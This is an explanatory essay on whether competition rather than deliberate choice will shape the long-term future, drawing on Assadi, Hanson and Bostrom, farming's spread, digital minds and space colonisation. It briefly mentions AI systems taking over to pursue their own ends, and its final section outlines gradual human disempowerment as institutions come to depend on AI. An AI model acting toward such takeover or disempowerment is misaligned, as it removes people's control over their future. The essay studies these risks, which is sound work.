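# Will competition decide the long-term future? Partial safeguards and the case for and against world government

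## What is an evolutionary future, and what could prevent one?

An evolutionary future is one in which competition between states, firms, or whatever other actors come to hold power steers the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Some writers expect competition to decide the long-term future unless something stops it, and a world government is the obvious candidate. Others expect a world government to decay, govern poorly, or make bad goals permanent.

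The term "evolutionary future" comes from Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Much of the case against world government as a remedy comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who asked in *Will World Government Rot?* (2021) whether global governance would become rigid with age, as firms, legal codes and empires seem to. Hanson and Assadi disagree less about the threat than about what would be worth sacrificing to remove it. In *On Evolved Values* (2021), Hanson agreed that only a strong government over all of civilisation could stop evolution from remaking our descendants' values, but he thought the drawbacks too great. Assadi does not recommend founding a world government either.

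### What the definition covers

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, Assadi sorted the usual worries about the long term into three: there might be no one left to make the future good, powerful people might steer it toward bad ends, or AI systems might take over and steer it toward their own ends. An evolutionary future is a further possibility, in which capable agents are everywhere but none of them controls the overall direction. His main historical model is agriculture, which he thinks spread because farmers could outnumber and outfight foragers.

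An evolutionary future is not bad by definition. Competition might lead to an outcome that nobody chose but that turns out rather well. The researcher Allan Dafoe coined a separate term, value erosion, for the loss of much of the future's potential value through competition. The claim that competition would cause such a loss needs its own argument.

An outcome isn't an evolutionary future merely because it was nobody's favourite. Suppose two blocs want very different things and settle on a halfway arrangement that neither would have picked alone. Assadi counts this as a chosen future because it falls within the blocs' bargaining range, the set of outcomes they could have agreed on beforehand. Only the dominant actors' agreement matters, so a pact among a few dictators could produce a chosen future that most people alive would have refused. The phrase "almost no one would have chosen" therefore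 sounds more democratic than the test Assadi applies.

A chosen future can also include competition. Firms compete for customers and politicians for votes under rules that somebody set up for a purpose. Assadi means competition that nobody set up, which arises from uncoordinated actions that serve no common goal.

A population of digital minds might be copied and edited for productivity until the survivors love work and have lost all interest in music. They would probably approve of their world, but Assadi asks instead what people would have chosen before the process began. He has good reason to, because many arrangements run better when the participants like them, so whoever inhabits the far future will probably endorse it however it came about. If their endorsement settled the matter, nearly every future would pass. But Assadi's test relies on the preferences of people who may have been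 wrong. A society that changed its mind through argument alone would also disappoint its ancestors, and it doesn't count as an evolutionary future only because competition did not cause the change. Since ideas compete too, that distinction will sometimes be hard to draw.

A future in which competition happens to deliver exactly what people would have chosen is hard to classify. Strictly, it is not an evolutionary future, because the world ends up no different from the one they wanted. But in the interview, Assadi said he was really interested in whether choice was possible at all, and by that standard this case belongs with the futures people didn't choose.

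He also sets aside near-term extinction, encounters with alien civilisations, and the question of whether anyone could ever know enough about the consequences of present actions to choose a distant future. The last omission is a large one, because even a perfectly coordinated world could miss its target through ignorance. Choosing the future would therefore take more than preventing an evolutionary one.

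### How everyone can lose

The underlying mechanism is the collective action problem, in which each actor gains by doing something that leaves the group worse off when everyone does it. The standard example is a shared pasture, which the ecologist Garrett Hardin made famous in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968).

Say 100 herders share a field, and each must decide whether to add one cow. The cow is worth 1 unit to its owner. It also does 2 units of damage to the grass, and that loss falls evenly on all 100 herders, at 0.02 each. A single herder's result then depends on what the others do:

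| | The other 99 hold back | The other 99 each add a cow |
|---|---|---|
| This herder holds back | 0 | −1.98 |
| This herder adds a cow | +0.98 | −1.00 |

Adding the cow pays 0.98 more in either column, so everyone adds one and ends at −1, when they would all have stayed at 0 if nobody had. Even a herder who foresees this does better by adding a cow. The outcome is worse than restraint only if a cow's total damage exceeds its owner's gain. Hardin put the gain at nearly +1 and the herdsman's share of the damage at a fraction of −1, but if one cow's damage had totaled exactly 1 unit, a hundred extra cows would have left everyone where they started.

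Over long periods, competition can change who the actors are as well as what they do, which this one-off example does not show. Suppose a few herders hold back on principle. They grow poorer than their neighbours, and if wealth lets people buy land or raise more children, the principled share of the population shrinks. Hanson argues more generally that anyone may choose not to compete for descendants, but must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking fraction of future behaviour.

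Recent work on AI restates the idea. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that competition might ensure that social functions are automated whether or not this makes people better off. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), on how societies could lose control to AI by small steps, quotes a blunter version from MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that once states have to compete, whatever works "becomes mandatory", whether or not it is good for people. "Mandatory" is a strong word, because how strongly competition constrains people depends on how much slack they have and how long it lasts. A herder rich enough not to miss one cow, for example, can hold back for years.

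An officer could make restraint the better choice for the herders by imposing a fine of more than 0.98 units for adding a cow. The herders could also watch and penalise one another without an officer. Or each could have a plot so secure that the neighbours' cattle could never get onto it, however many the neighbours kept. Assadi considers the equivalent remedies for a civilisation: a world government, strong multilateral coordination and a strong defensive advantage.

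### World government and singleton

The sociologist Max Weber, in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919), defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a given territory. Assadi's world government also has a monopoly on legitimate force, but over all of human civilisation, including any part of it in space, rather than over a given territory.

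The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) begins with a looser definition, in which all humankind is united under one common political authority. The international-law scholar Richard Falk, whom the entry discusses, used a stricter one that required, among other things, general disarmament of states and a global legislature with powers of enforcement. Under the Weberian definition, a world government might be federal or centralised, elected or tyrannical. It could allow local police forces and even regional armies, provided they used force only with its permission. Today's global institutions are far from being a world government. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with civilian nuclear power from a country that seeks a bomb, but it cannot compel that country to stop.

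The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a more abstract notion, the singleton, which he defines in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could be a singleton. Even a moral code could be one, without any government, if it spread everywhere because its followers favoured one another and it coordinated behaviour tightly enough.

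A world government does not seem to always meet Bostrom's own conditions for a singleton, although he describes it as one type of singleton among many. For example, a government could hold the monopoly on legitimate force for a century and then face a rebellion it could not put down. It would have been a world government for that century, but never a singleton. A government that ruled every human being but had an alien civilisation for a neighbour would also be a world government in Assadi's sense without being a singleton. If Earth had a single government but independent human colonies lay within reach, that government would be neither.

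Bostrom's definition of a singleton includes the ability to solve global coordination problems, so a singleton could, almost by definition, stop unwanted competition. A government does not necessarily have that ability just because it has no rivals. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson judged that existing forms of government do not seem able to manage a whole world, and that a world government built on them probably would not last long.

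### Three questions

Assadi arranges his conditions as a flowchart, which amounts to asking the following in order.

1. Is there a world government? If so, its leaders can ban practices that bring military or economic advantage but have long-run effects nobody wants. If not, go on.
2. Is there strong multilateral coordination, meaning an agreement among independent powers that reliably stops advantageous but unwanted actions? If not, go on.
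3. Is there a strong defensive advantage, meaning that a group can ignore its competitors without losing its territory or its way of life? If not, the result is an evolutionary future.

The line between the first two questions is blurry. Assadi is unsure whether the United States was one state or many under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789, and a worldwide union of that kind would be just as hard to classify. The classification matters little, because a yes to either question would make it possible to avoid an evolutionary future.

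According to Assadi, an evolutionary future is guaranteed if the answer to all three questions is no, but a single yes only makes it possible to avoid one. A world government might choose not to use its powers, or might use them for a while and then break up. It might also fail to halt selection while it lasts. Hanson argues that if a democratic world government set rules about who may reproduce, selection would favour those best at gaining influence over that government. Under an autocracy, he argues, it would favour those best at pleasing the autocrat.

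The three conditions are also defined in different ways, which the flowchart does not show. Strong coordination and strong defensive advantage are defined by their results, namely that the agreement reliably works or that the group really can ignore its rivals. The main difficulty is achieving either one, since doing so mostly prevents an evolutionary future for as long as the condition lasts. World government is defined only by who holds legitimate force. A yes to the first question, whether there is a world government, therefore leaves the most uncertainty about what happens next, which is why so much of the dispute concerns how such a government would behave.

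Three noes also don't guarantee an evolutionary future as firmly as the chart suggests. Assadi argues that they do mainly by finding no other way out. "I don't see how one can be avoided," he told Hear This Idea. Luck is one possible fourth way out. In a note appended to his essay, Hanson allowed that evolution might have many resting points, and that at one of them the pursuit of reproduction might also happen to serve some other set of values. He doubted that anyone could preserve the conditions for such a coincidence for long, and even then the resting point itself might drift. That seems a good reason not to count on luck, but it doesn't rule luck out. The claim that three noes lead to an evolutionary future is best read as a strong presumption. Readers who accept it can multiply the chances of the three noes, each conditional on the ones before, to get a lower bound on the probability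 of an evolutionary future.

### Two meanings of "default"

People who write about this subject often call an evolutionary future the default, a word with two easily confused meanings. It can mean what will happen unless someone deliberately prevents it, or what is most likely to happen once the chance of prevention is taken into account. If there were a 70% chance that some safeguard would appear and work, and an evolutionary future were certain otherwise, that future would be the default in the first sense but have a probability of 30%.

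In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) described scenarios in which unchecked evolution eliminates everything we care about. He argued that only a singleton could avert disaster if future conditions made such paths the default. He said he was not predicting this outcome and had no strong reason to think conditions would or would not be like that. A year later, in *What is a Singleton?*, he judged it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, which is consistent with his earlier view.

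Even the claim about what happens without prevention depends on facts nobody yet knows. People have to create a world government or a treaty, but a defensive advantage may exist without anyone planning it. For example, the sea protected foragers on the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, from farming peoples until ships could reach them. If distances in space protect settlements in the same way, competition among them might not decide the future even if nobody tried to stop it, and an evolutionary future would then not be the default in either sense of the word. Assadi leaves that possibility open and gives no probability for the overall forecast. He concludes that ruling out an evolutionary future would be a serious mistake, and a person could agree while still thinking such a future unlikely.

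## Has competition overridden human choice before, and could it do so again?

Farming began to spread about 12,000 years ago. If Assadi is right that competition drove that spread, one of the largest changes ever in how people live came about in much the same way as an evolutionary future would.

### How farming spread

Assadi thinks farming replaced foraging roughly as follows. Farmers got more food from a given piece of land than foragers did, so farming societies could support more people. As populations grew, the two kinds of society fought over land, and the farmers tended to win because there were more of them. Foragers had to leave, die or start farming. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone farmed. The geographer Jared Diamond called the transition humanity's worst mistake. Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it on humanity's behalf.

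Farming was probably not an easier way to live than foraging, and this account doesn't require it to have been. In *Cultivation of cereals by the first farmers was not more productive than foraging*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2011) estimated how much food each way of life returned per hour of work, using data on recent foragers and on farmers with hand tools and plenty of land. He counted the time farmers spent husking and grinding, and growing grain that would rot in storage or go back into the ground as seed. Farmers averaged 1,041 kilocalories an hour, about 63% of the foragers' 1,662. Adjusting for risk and for the long wait between planting and eating lowered the figure to 58 or 59%.

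These numbers are rough. The foragers' returns varied a great deal, and the unadjusted gap fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance in one of Bowles's two tests. He also had to use recent people as stand-ins for people who lived some ten thousand years earlier. But the true gap may have been wider, because most of the biases he lists favor the farmers. The recent farmers had metal tools and much-improved crops, while recent foragers live on poorer land than their predecessors did.

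Bowles uses the difference between average and marginal returns to explain why anyone took up farming if it was less rewarding than foraging. A foraging family that plants a small garden gives up only its least rewarding hours of foraging, so the garden can be worthwhile even if farming is less rewarding on average. Full-time farming is harder to justify, because the family must also give up its best hours of foraging. He suggests that it was still worthwhile for a few groups in unusual places, and that it spread from them because settled mothers could raise more children and people with stored grain and livestock to protect had reason to invest in weapons. The economists Robert Rowthorn and Paul Seabright had already connected farming with defence in a 2010 working paper, which Collins discusses in *Warfare and the transition to agriculture*. Men who can guard a granary can also raid one,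 so a village that armed to defend itself made its neighbours less safe, and they then had to arm too.

Some researchers don't accept even the first step, that farmers got more from the land. Bowles has little doubt that they did, but *The Socioecology of Territory Size and a "Work-Around" Hypothesis* proposes that farmers were no better than foragers at drawing energy from a territory, and that rising population pushed both into larger settlements and more intensive harvesting. The anthropologist Mark Nathan Cohen, in *Rethinking the Origins of Agriculture*, likewise thinks people took up farming mostly because they had to, as their populations outgrew the supply of foods they were used to eating. On these views, population growth came first and helped cause farming. Competition between groups might still explain why farming spread, but would explain much less about why farming began.

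Cohen also estimates that population grew by only about 0.1% a year after farming arrived. Another anthropologist, Patricia Lambert, suggested that reproductive success may have mattered more than health in the rise of farming. Cohen replies that nobody could have noticed such a small advantage, whereas people would certainly have noticed getting sicker. That is a good argument against the idea that people became farmers in order to have more descendants, but not against selection, which works whether or not anyone notices. At 0.1% a year, a population grows by about 2.5% in a 25-year generation and nearly 150-fold in 5,000 years, if there is enough land.

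Genetic evidence from Europe fits the idea that farming populations themselves spread, not just the practice of farming. In *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022) refer to substantial evidence from ancient DNA that one population largely replaced another across prehistoric Europe. DNA can't settle whether the newcomers displaced the earlier population by fighting, carrying diseases or having more children. Farming also didn't take over everywhere at once. According to *Spread of the cycles*, it arose independently at least six to ten times, and some groups that had tried it went back to foraging.

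### The health of early farmers

Most of the evidence that farming made life worse comes from skeletons. Hunger or illness in childhood can stunt growth and leave grooves in the tooth enamel and porous patches in the skull. A 1984 survey co-edited by Cohen found that health declined in 19 of 21 societies that took up farming, according to a later review quoted in Discover's *Grain, disease, and innovation*. The Discover piece warns that the trend is less clear-cut than the review's abstract suggests. Cohen acknowledges partial exceptions in Southeast Asia, where the main crop was rice, but still considers the decline one of the more robust generalisations about prehistory. In Ohio State University's *How the last 12000 years have shaped what humans are today*, the anthropologist Clark Spencer Larsen says farming led to more infectious disease, a narrower diet and more violent conflict, but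 also did people plenty of good.

Height is the most convenient measure but also the easiest to misread, because it depends heavily on genes. European foragers had genes for tallness, and *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* reports that the height predicted from people's DNA dropped sharply when farming arrived. Farmers with different ancestors might therefore have been shorter than foragers even on the same food.

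Marciniak and colleagues tried to separate the effects of genes and health on height. They compared the heights of 167 prehistoric Europeans, estimated from their long bones, with the heights predicted from their DNA. People of the Neolithic, when farming first took hold, were 3.82 cm shorter than predicted, relative to the people before them (P = 0.040). When the researchers adjusted more fully for ancestry, the shortfall shrank to 2.82 cm and could easily have been chance (P = 0.12). Only 23 of the 167 people had lived before farming, and the genetic predictions explained just 8% of the variation in height. This is modest evidence that the first European farmers had harder childhoods, and it suggests that earlier comparisons of height, some of which put the difference at 10 cm, overstated the effect of health.

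According to Popular Archaeology's *Human evolution in the Holocene Epoch*, a much larger study of 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites found that bodies had become smaller before people took up farming, then stayed about the same size in the regions where domestication began. That fits Cohen's view that hardship drove people into farming at least as well as it fits the view that farming caused the hardship. However, *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming* (Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock, 2016), a study of 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe, found stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by some 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

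The most telling pattern for Assadi's purposes is in the central Mediterranean, where bodies shrank as the population grew. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers' bodies may have diverted energy from growth to reproduction. If so, farming spread partly because it produced more people, even though they grew up smaller. Bowles, writing in New Scientist (2011), cautioned that crowding and close contact with animals could have made farmers ill even if their technology was good. That is true, but the crowding came with farming, so anyone deciding whether to farm would have had to take it into account.

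### What nobody wrote down

Assadi's definition depends on what people would have chosen, which we can't learn from skeletons. He acknowledged to Hear This Idea that no early farmers left memoirs saying they never wanted to farm. Some of them may have thought a settled home and more surviving children were worth being shorter. Robin Hanson notes in the *Introduction* to *The Age of Em* (2016) that another attraction of farming was a much more reliable supply of alcohol.

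It is also unclear who could have made the choice. The transition to farming took so long that no generation had to choose between a world of foragers and a world of farmers. Most people would have faced small local decisions, such as whether to plant a little more this year, and the combined result could horrify people who found each decision sensible.

The case for Assadi's reading is therefore uneven. Almost certainly, nobody could have controlled the overall outcome, since Stone Age people had no way to coordinate across a continent. Competition very likely did much to spread farming in at least some regions. Most foragers would plausibly have rejected the result, given what they stood to lose, but we can only guess at their preferences. Assadi concedes that a world government able to solve global coordination problems was technologically impossible for most of history, so people's failure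 to choose then is weak evidence that they will fail when they have better tools.

### Freedom in the modern world

The last few centuries look very different. Average incomes are far above subsistence, the minimum people need to survive and replace themselves, and societies keep many practices that appear to put them at a disadvantage. Assadi's example is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. Some choices also last. John Adams predicted in 1787 that America's new institutions would not entirely wear out for thousands of years, and they have so far survived more than two centuries of upheaval. The major religions have lasted far longer. If competition were as powerful as Assadi's account of farming suggests, one might expect it to have eliminated more of these practices and institutions.

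Hanson gives more examples. Americans spent about 4% of national income on medicine in 1930 and 18% by the time he wrote, and he thinks there are plausible arguments that much spending on medicine, education and finance exceeds what is useful. People in rich countries have few children though they could afford many, which he calls the most dramatic sign that our behaviour is biologically maladaptive, meaning that we leave fewer descendants than we could.

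Some of these examples are weaker than they look. A religion that takes up its members' time and money may have lasted because it also gave them an advantage, by helping them trust one another and encouraging them to have large families. Constitutions may survive because they work well. A country that forgoes cheap nuclear electricity is at a disadvantage, but perhaps not one large enough for a rival to exploit. And since farming took thousands of years to displace foraging, a few decades of energy policy are little evidence of what competition does in the end. Still, the income figures are hard to explain away, because billions of people today can afford to do things that don't help them or their societies compete.

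### Hanson's dream time

Hanson accepts all of this but argues that it won't last. In a 2009 essay, *This Is the Dream Time*, he described the present as a short interval in which people can live by strange beliefs and unadaptive values. *The Delusional Future of Free Association*, in First Things, quotes a passage in which he predicts that our distant descendants will shake their heads at how few children we had and how much we spent on medicine and education that did little good.

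Hanson gives two reasons why competition is so lax at the moment. The first is that wealth protects people from their mistakes. A subsistence fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are may starve, while a well-paid office worker can be wrong about nearly everything outside work and still live to old age. The second is the speed of change. He argues that farming changed people's surroundings faster than genetic selection could adapt people to them, and that industry now changes them too fast even for cultural selection.

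Rapid technological change can keep competition from making a practice dominant. Suppose 1% of societies adopt a practice that makes them grow 0.5% a year faster than the rest. They would need about 920 years to make up half the total. If technology changes so quickly that a different practice becomes advantageous every 50 years, the first one gets only from 1% to about 1.3% before it loses its advantage. Assadi makes the same point with the old complaint that generals always fight the last war, which makes sense only if the next war differs from the last one. If technological change slows or stops, selection will have time to make the advantageous practice dominant.

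He draws on Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that theories in which people shape technology and theories in which technology shapes people can both be right under different conditions. The most important condition is scale. People in a single town or decade may have a lot of free choice, but across a continent and over several centuries, military and economic competition can eliminate choices that leave a society at a disadvantage. On this view, modern freedom and the spread of farming don't contradict each other.

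Rapid change does not stop selection, however. The Broad Institute's *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* describes evidence that selection on human genes has sped up. New conditions can strengthen selection by making old traits harmful. Nobody has comparable data for institutions, so Hanson's claim that culture can't keep up with industry remains a reasonable conjecture. Hanson has also criticised his own essay in *Dreamtime Drift*, on his blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that he had failed to notice how much faster cultures now change from within, and had not thought enough about how painful a return to stronger selection might be.

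### Why growth per head must end

The forecast that the dream time will end depends mostly on limits to growth. Suppose the world economy grows by 2% a year for another 10,000 years, about as long as people have farmed. Output would multiply by roughly 10^86. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, so each atom would have to support a million times the output of today's entire world economy. In Hanson's own illustration, output grows by a factor of 10^3000 over a million years, which takes growth of only about 0.7% a year.

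Better designs can get more value from the same material, but Assadi argued on Hear This Idea that this has limits. Under fixed laws of nature, he said, there is probably a best way to do most kinds of task, such as cooling a room or growing food, and improvements yield less and less as technology approaches it. He credited the argument to the engineer Eric Drexler. Hanson adds that virtual worlds could become endlessly more detailed, but that creatures like us would soon stop getting much out of the extra detail. Both arguments seem right for anything resembling human life, but neither shows when growth would reach its limit. Hanson's own timescale is billions of years or more, though compounding at anything like current rates would bring the end of growth much closer.

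A ceiling on total output makes people poor only if the population keeps growing, as it did in the world Thomas Malthus described, where extra food led to extra people until incomes fell back to subsistence. If output stops growing when the average income is 100 times subsistence, and population then grows by 1% a year, average income falls to subsistence in about 460 years. At 0.1% a year, Cohen's figure for early farmers, it takes about 4,600 years.

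### Whether population would catch up

Societies now tend to have far fewer children as they become rich, which seems to count against Malthus. The usual reply is that some groups are exceptions. In his original essay, which he partly reproduces in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson pointed to the Hutterites, a communal Christian group with very large families. People often make the same point about the Amish. If such a group made up one person in a thousand and grew by 3% a year while everyone else declined by 0.5%, it would be half the population in about 200 years.

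But the calculation assumes that the group's children will live as their parents did. Suppose each couple in the group raises five children, and those who leave have small families like the rest of the society they join. Five children per couple means 2.5 times as many people in the next generation, so the group grows only if more than 40% of the children stay (ignoring converts). If 30% stay, the group shrinks by a quarter every generation, even if every couple that stays has five children. Kevin Kuruc and others dispute the demographic argument in the research note *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*. Assadi recommended the note on Hear This Idea and called the question open.

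A defender of the argument can reply that selection favors groups whose children stay, as well as groups with large families, and that over enough centuries a single successful group might be enough. That is possible, but the group would have to keep its habits while growing from a small minority into most of humanity. Today's high-fertility groups live inside much larger societies, which buy their goods and provide national defense. Nobody knows whether their way of life could survive without those societies. The argument's premise would be much more likely to hold for digital minds, since anyone with the hardware could copy them.

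Even Hanson allows that population might not catch up if a government spanning the universe strictly regulated reproduction, or if many immovable local governments all enforced similar rules. He doesn't expect that much coordination soon, and warns that sloppy attempts at regulation would favour whoever was best at evading them.

Doubts about fertility weaken the forecast of poverty more than the forecast of renewed competition. A world with a stable population and comfortable incomes could still contain rival states and firms. If technology had stopped changing, those with a small lasting advantage would have enough time to displace the rest. People in such a world might be rich but have little say over which ways of life survived.

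## How could competition change minds, values and ways of life?

Assadi describes two ways competition could stop people from choosing their future. It could trap them in a practice that hardly anyone likes, because whoever gives it up falls behind those who don't. Industry eventually transformed the farming societies that had displaced foragers, but if technology stops advancing, no later revolution will make a bad practice obsolete. Competition could also change what people want, by favouring those who already want whatever happens to win.

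Whether competition traps people in a practice they dislike or changes their values affects what a later intervention could achieve. Trapped people still want to get out, so a world government that formed after a thousand years could ban the practice. If competition had changed everyone's values by then, the same government would act on the new values, and even a free, well-coordinated choice would reflect them. A trap that lasts long enough may also change people's values, since those who mind it least will usually do best in it.

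### Bostrom's two scenarios

In 2004 Bostrom imagined a world of uploads, minds made by scanning a brain in fine detail and running the result on a computer. Researchers learn to isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to faculties from other minds. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, so they earn more. An upload that hires a specialist module to do its accounts no longer needs to know any arithmetic. Later it hires a language module, and finally an executive module that inspects its goals and makes its decisions. Uploads that prefer to do things for themselves may enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but more efficient uploads outcompete them over time.

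In this scenario, a series of changes that each save someone money might leave only specialised modules that feel nothing, even though nobody set out to abolish consciousness. Bostrom calls the result an uninhabited society because it would have wealth and technology but nobody to benefit from them.

The scenario assumes that a mind works more efficiently in pieces than whole, and that the pieces have no experiences even when they work together. Bostrom notes that the first assumption could be wrong, because a mathematics module might have to fit its language module so closely that splitting them would not be more efficient. Companies face a similar choice between doing a job in-house and buying it in, and they still do plenty in-house. Bostrom claims only that nobody can yet rule the scenario out.

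In his other scenario, minds stay conscious but lose most of what makes consciousness worth having. People enjoy jokes, games, art, friendship and sex partly because enjoying them once helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. In a different economy, the fittest worker might do only dull, repetitive work, improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Play might survive competition if it remained useful as a signal, though Bostrom is sceptical. Biologists explain many extravagant displays as signals that are hard to fake: only a healthy peacock can sustain an enormous tail. Dancing and poetry may likewise show fitness or intelligence, and advanced minds might still need such signals. But much natural display serves to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce by copying. An auditor able to inspect a mind directly would also make display unnecessary, much as lenders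 already look at bank statements rather than wristwatches. Some hard-to-fake signals are also difficult to value for their own sake, such as the public destruction of wealth at the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, a people of the Pacific Northwest. The point about auditors seems the strongest objection, but it depends on inspections that work on minds trying to cheat them.

### How flourishing loses ground

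Bostrom calls agents eudaimonic, from the Greek word for flourishing, if they keep consciousness and an interest in activities such as music and parties. Their rivals, fitness-maximisers, put everything into spreading themselves. Suppose the two kinds start with equal wealth. The fitness-maximisers reinvest all they earn and grow by 3% a year, while the eudaimonic agents spend some of their income on the activities they enjoy and grow by 2%. After 100 years the eudaimonic agents own 27% of the total wealth, and after 500 years less than 1%.

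By then they are also about 20,000 times richer than when they started. Bostrom therefore distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". The eudaimonic agents might lose their resources and die out, or they might prosper indefinitely while their share of the world shrinks towards nothing. He doubts that they could keep their property against much stronger neighbours. Even if they could, he would count the outcome as a disaster, because the fitness-maximisers would have taken resources that could have supported more flourishing lives.

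If eudaimonic agents grow more slowly than other agents for long enough, their share must fall. But Bostrom assumes that they grow more slowly, and they might not. A worker who takes Sundays off may get more done than one who never stops. If play likewise adds at least as much output as it takes away, eudaimonic agents have no disadvantage.

Their numbers could still dwindle if their values changed. If 1% of each generation lost interest in everything except growth, and nobody changed in the other direction, 37% of the original kind would be left after 100 generations. Bostrom thinks markets would do little to stop this, because paying to keep flourishing minds in existence is another collective action problem.

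### Minds that can be copied

Genetic evolution would take many generations to change human nature this much. Software minds could change far faster. A new copy of an upload needs no childhood, and Bostrom suggests that an upload population could double in days or less. Selection can be fast even if the population doesn't grow. Suppose one variety of worker makes up 1% of all digital minds, and every month hardware owners replace a tenth of the other minds with copies of that variety. It would become the majority within seven months, whereas the advantageous practice in the earlier example took about 920 years.

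Competition could act on differences that already exist among people. Bostrom thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would upload their minds if they could, make many copies of themselves and gladly give up their leisure to make more. If copying were unregulated, their copies would come to dominate the population. Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a society of uploaded minds, which he calls emulations, where competition among copies keeps wages close to the cost of running them. A guaranteed income would not help for long if copying stayed unrestricted, because the population could grow much faster than its resources, even if the civilisation expanded in every direction at the speed of light.

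Assadi suggests that competition might give digital minds better concentration, more commitment to their jobs, more joy in work or more fear of doing it badly. Joy and fear might raise output equally, and then selection for output would favour both to the same degree. So the argument that competition would produce devoted workers is much stronger than any prediction about whether they would be happy.

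Copying might also change what counts as an individual. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that selection would favour groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group. A worker ant gives its life for a colony of close relatives, and a copied mind might accept deletion even more readily if the group kept others almost identical to it. Alex_Altair and Kaj_Sotala's summary on the forum LessWrong attributes these groups' advantage mostly to the ability to duplicate minds easily and preserve the ones with useful traits. Shulman thought such groups might be more likely to override human values, but also that their internal discipline might help solve global coordination problems.

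The same technology could also prevent change. Uploads could check every copy against the original before running it, and Assadi notes that the makers of an advanced AI might restore it to an earlier state if its goals drifted. Copying therefore speeds up selection only when those in charge of it allow variants to compete. Bostrom doubts that checking copies would be enough, because minds also change as they learn, and people combining modules may get results they didn't expect. He thinks ruling out all such change might require a completely static society.

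### Burning the cosmic commons

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, applied selection to space colonisation. His colonists send out "seeds", ships that can start a new colony at an "oasis", meaning a star or some other place with usable resources. The new colony grows for a while and then launches seeds of its own. If it launches N seeds, and on average A must set out for one to survive the trip, the expected number of surviving offspring is

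G = N / A.

The colonists choose when to launch, how far and how fast to fly, and how sturdy to make their ships. A population can stay at the frontier only if G is at least 1. Of the strategies that meet this condition, the one with the highest average speed, including time spent at oases, will lead the expansion.

Hanson's main result is that G, the average number of surviving offspring per colony, equals 1 at a stable frontier. If colonies averaged two surviving offspring, some colonists could launch earlier with fewer ships, or send ships farther and lose more of them. They would still replace themselves, and they would pull ahead of everyone else. This is possible whenever G is above 1, so the frontier stabilizes only when G falls to 1. A colony that launches a thousand ships then expects to lose 999 of them, and all the growth at one star goes into replacing ships lost on the way to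 the next. Sturdy ships become extremely valuable. If the risk per light-year is constant, a million ships built to penetrate twice as far are worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), the frontier ends up in the hands of colonists who value whatever keeps them there, even if none of the first colonists wanted this. Hanson reaches this result by assuming that colonists' values vary or mutate enough for some to favour rapid expansion, and that each colony is free to act on its own values. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, that the process runs for a long time, and that nobody enforces property rights in unsettled oases, so whoever lands first gets them. In his account, the mix of personalities among our descendants depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

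The model suggests that colonists would use the resources they could exploit quickly and leave much of the rest, though people sometimes take the title to mean that they would use up everything. Projects such as collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile, so a region could look nearly untouched after the frontier had passed. Selection does not always favour leaving early, either. If the risk in flight is constant, frontier colonists wait until growth at their oasis has begun to slow.

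The model predicts much less about what happens behind the frontier, where most of the settled universe would eventually lie. Hanson predicts that stragglers will hurry after the others, but only to the extent that they keep their ancestors' values. He says the model's most serious omission may be slower waves of colonists with different values. A wave moving at 90% of the speed of the first would cover about 73% as much space, and might live on what the first left behind. Critics also reply that patient altruists could expand just as fast.

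Even at the frontier, selection needs many generations to work. *Space races*, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances, and that ships sent very long distances would go through few. Crossing a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide takes 10,000 generations in hops of 10 light-years, but ten in hops of 10,000. A civilisation that launched most of its ships from home could settle an enormous region before its values had much chance to change.

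### When institutions no longer need people

Bostrom and Hanson describe selection acting on whole populations of minds. Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition could displace people much sooner, through institutions that already exist. Economies, cultures and states serve human interests reasonably well, they say, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and, less obviously, because these institutions can't work without people. That dependence would end if AI could do nearly everything people do, and do it better or more cheaply.

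In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so production largely follows what workers want to buy. If firms replaced workers with AI, less money would reach households and a growing share of production might serve other ends. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government that taxed AI companies and used automated police would have less to fear from its citizens. The paper compares such a government to states that live on oil revenue, which tend to depend less on their people. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers would eventually have none left. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human followers.

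All of this could happen without any AI seeking power. A firm that insists on human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that keeps people in charge of its defences may fall behind its rivals. Trying to repair one institution can also put more strain on another. For example, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income would make people dependent on a state that no longer needed them.

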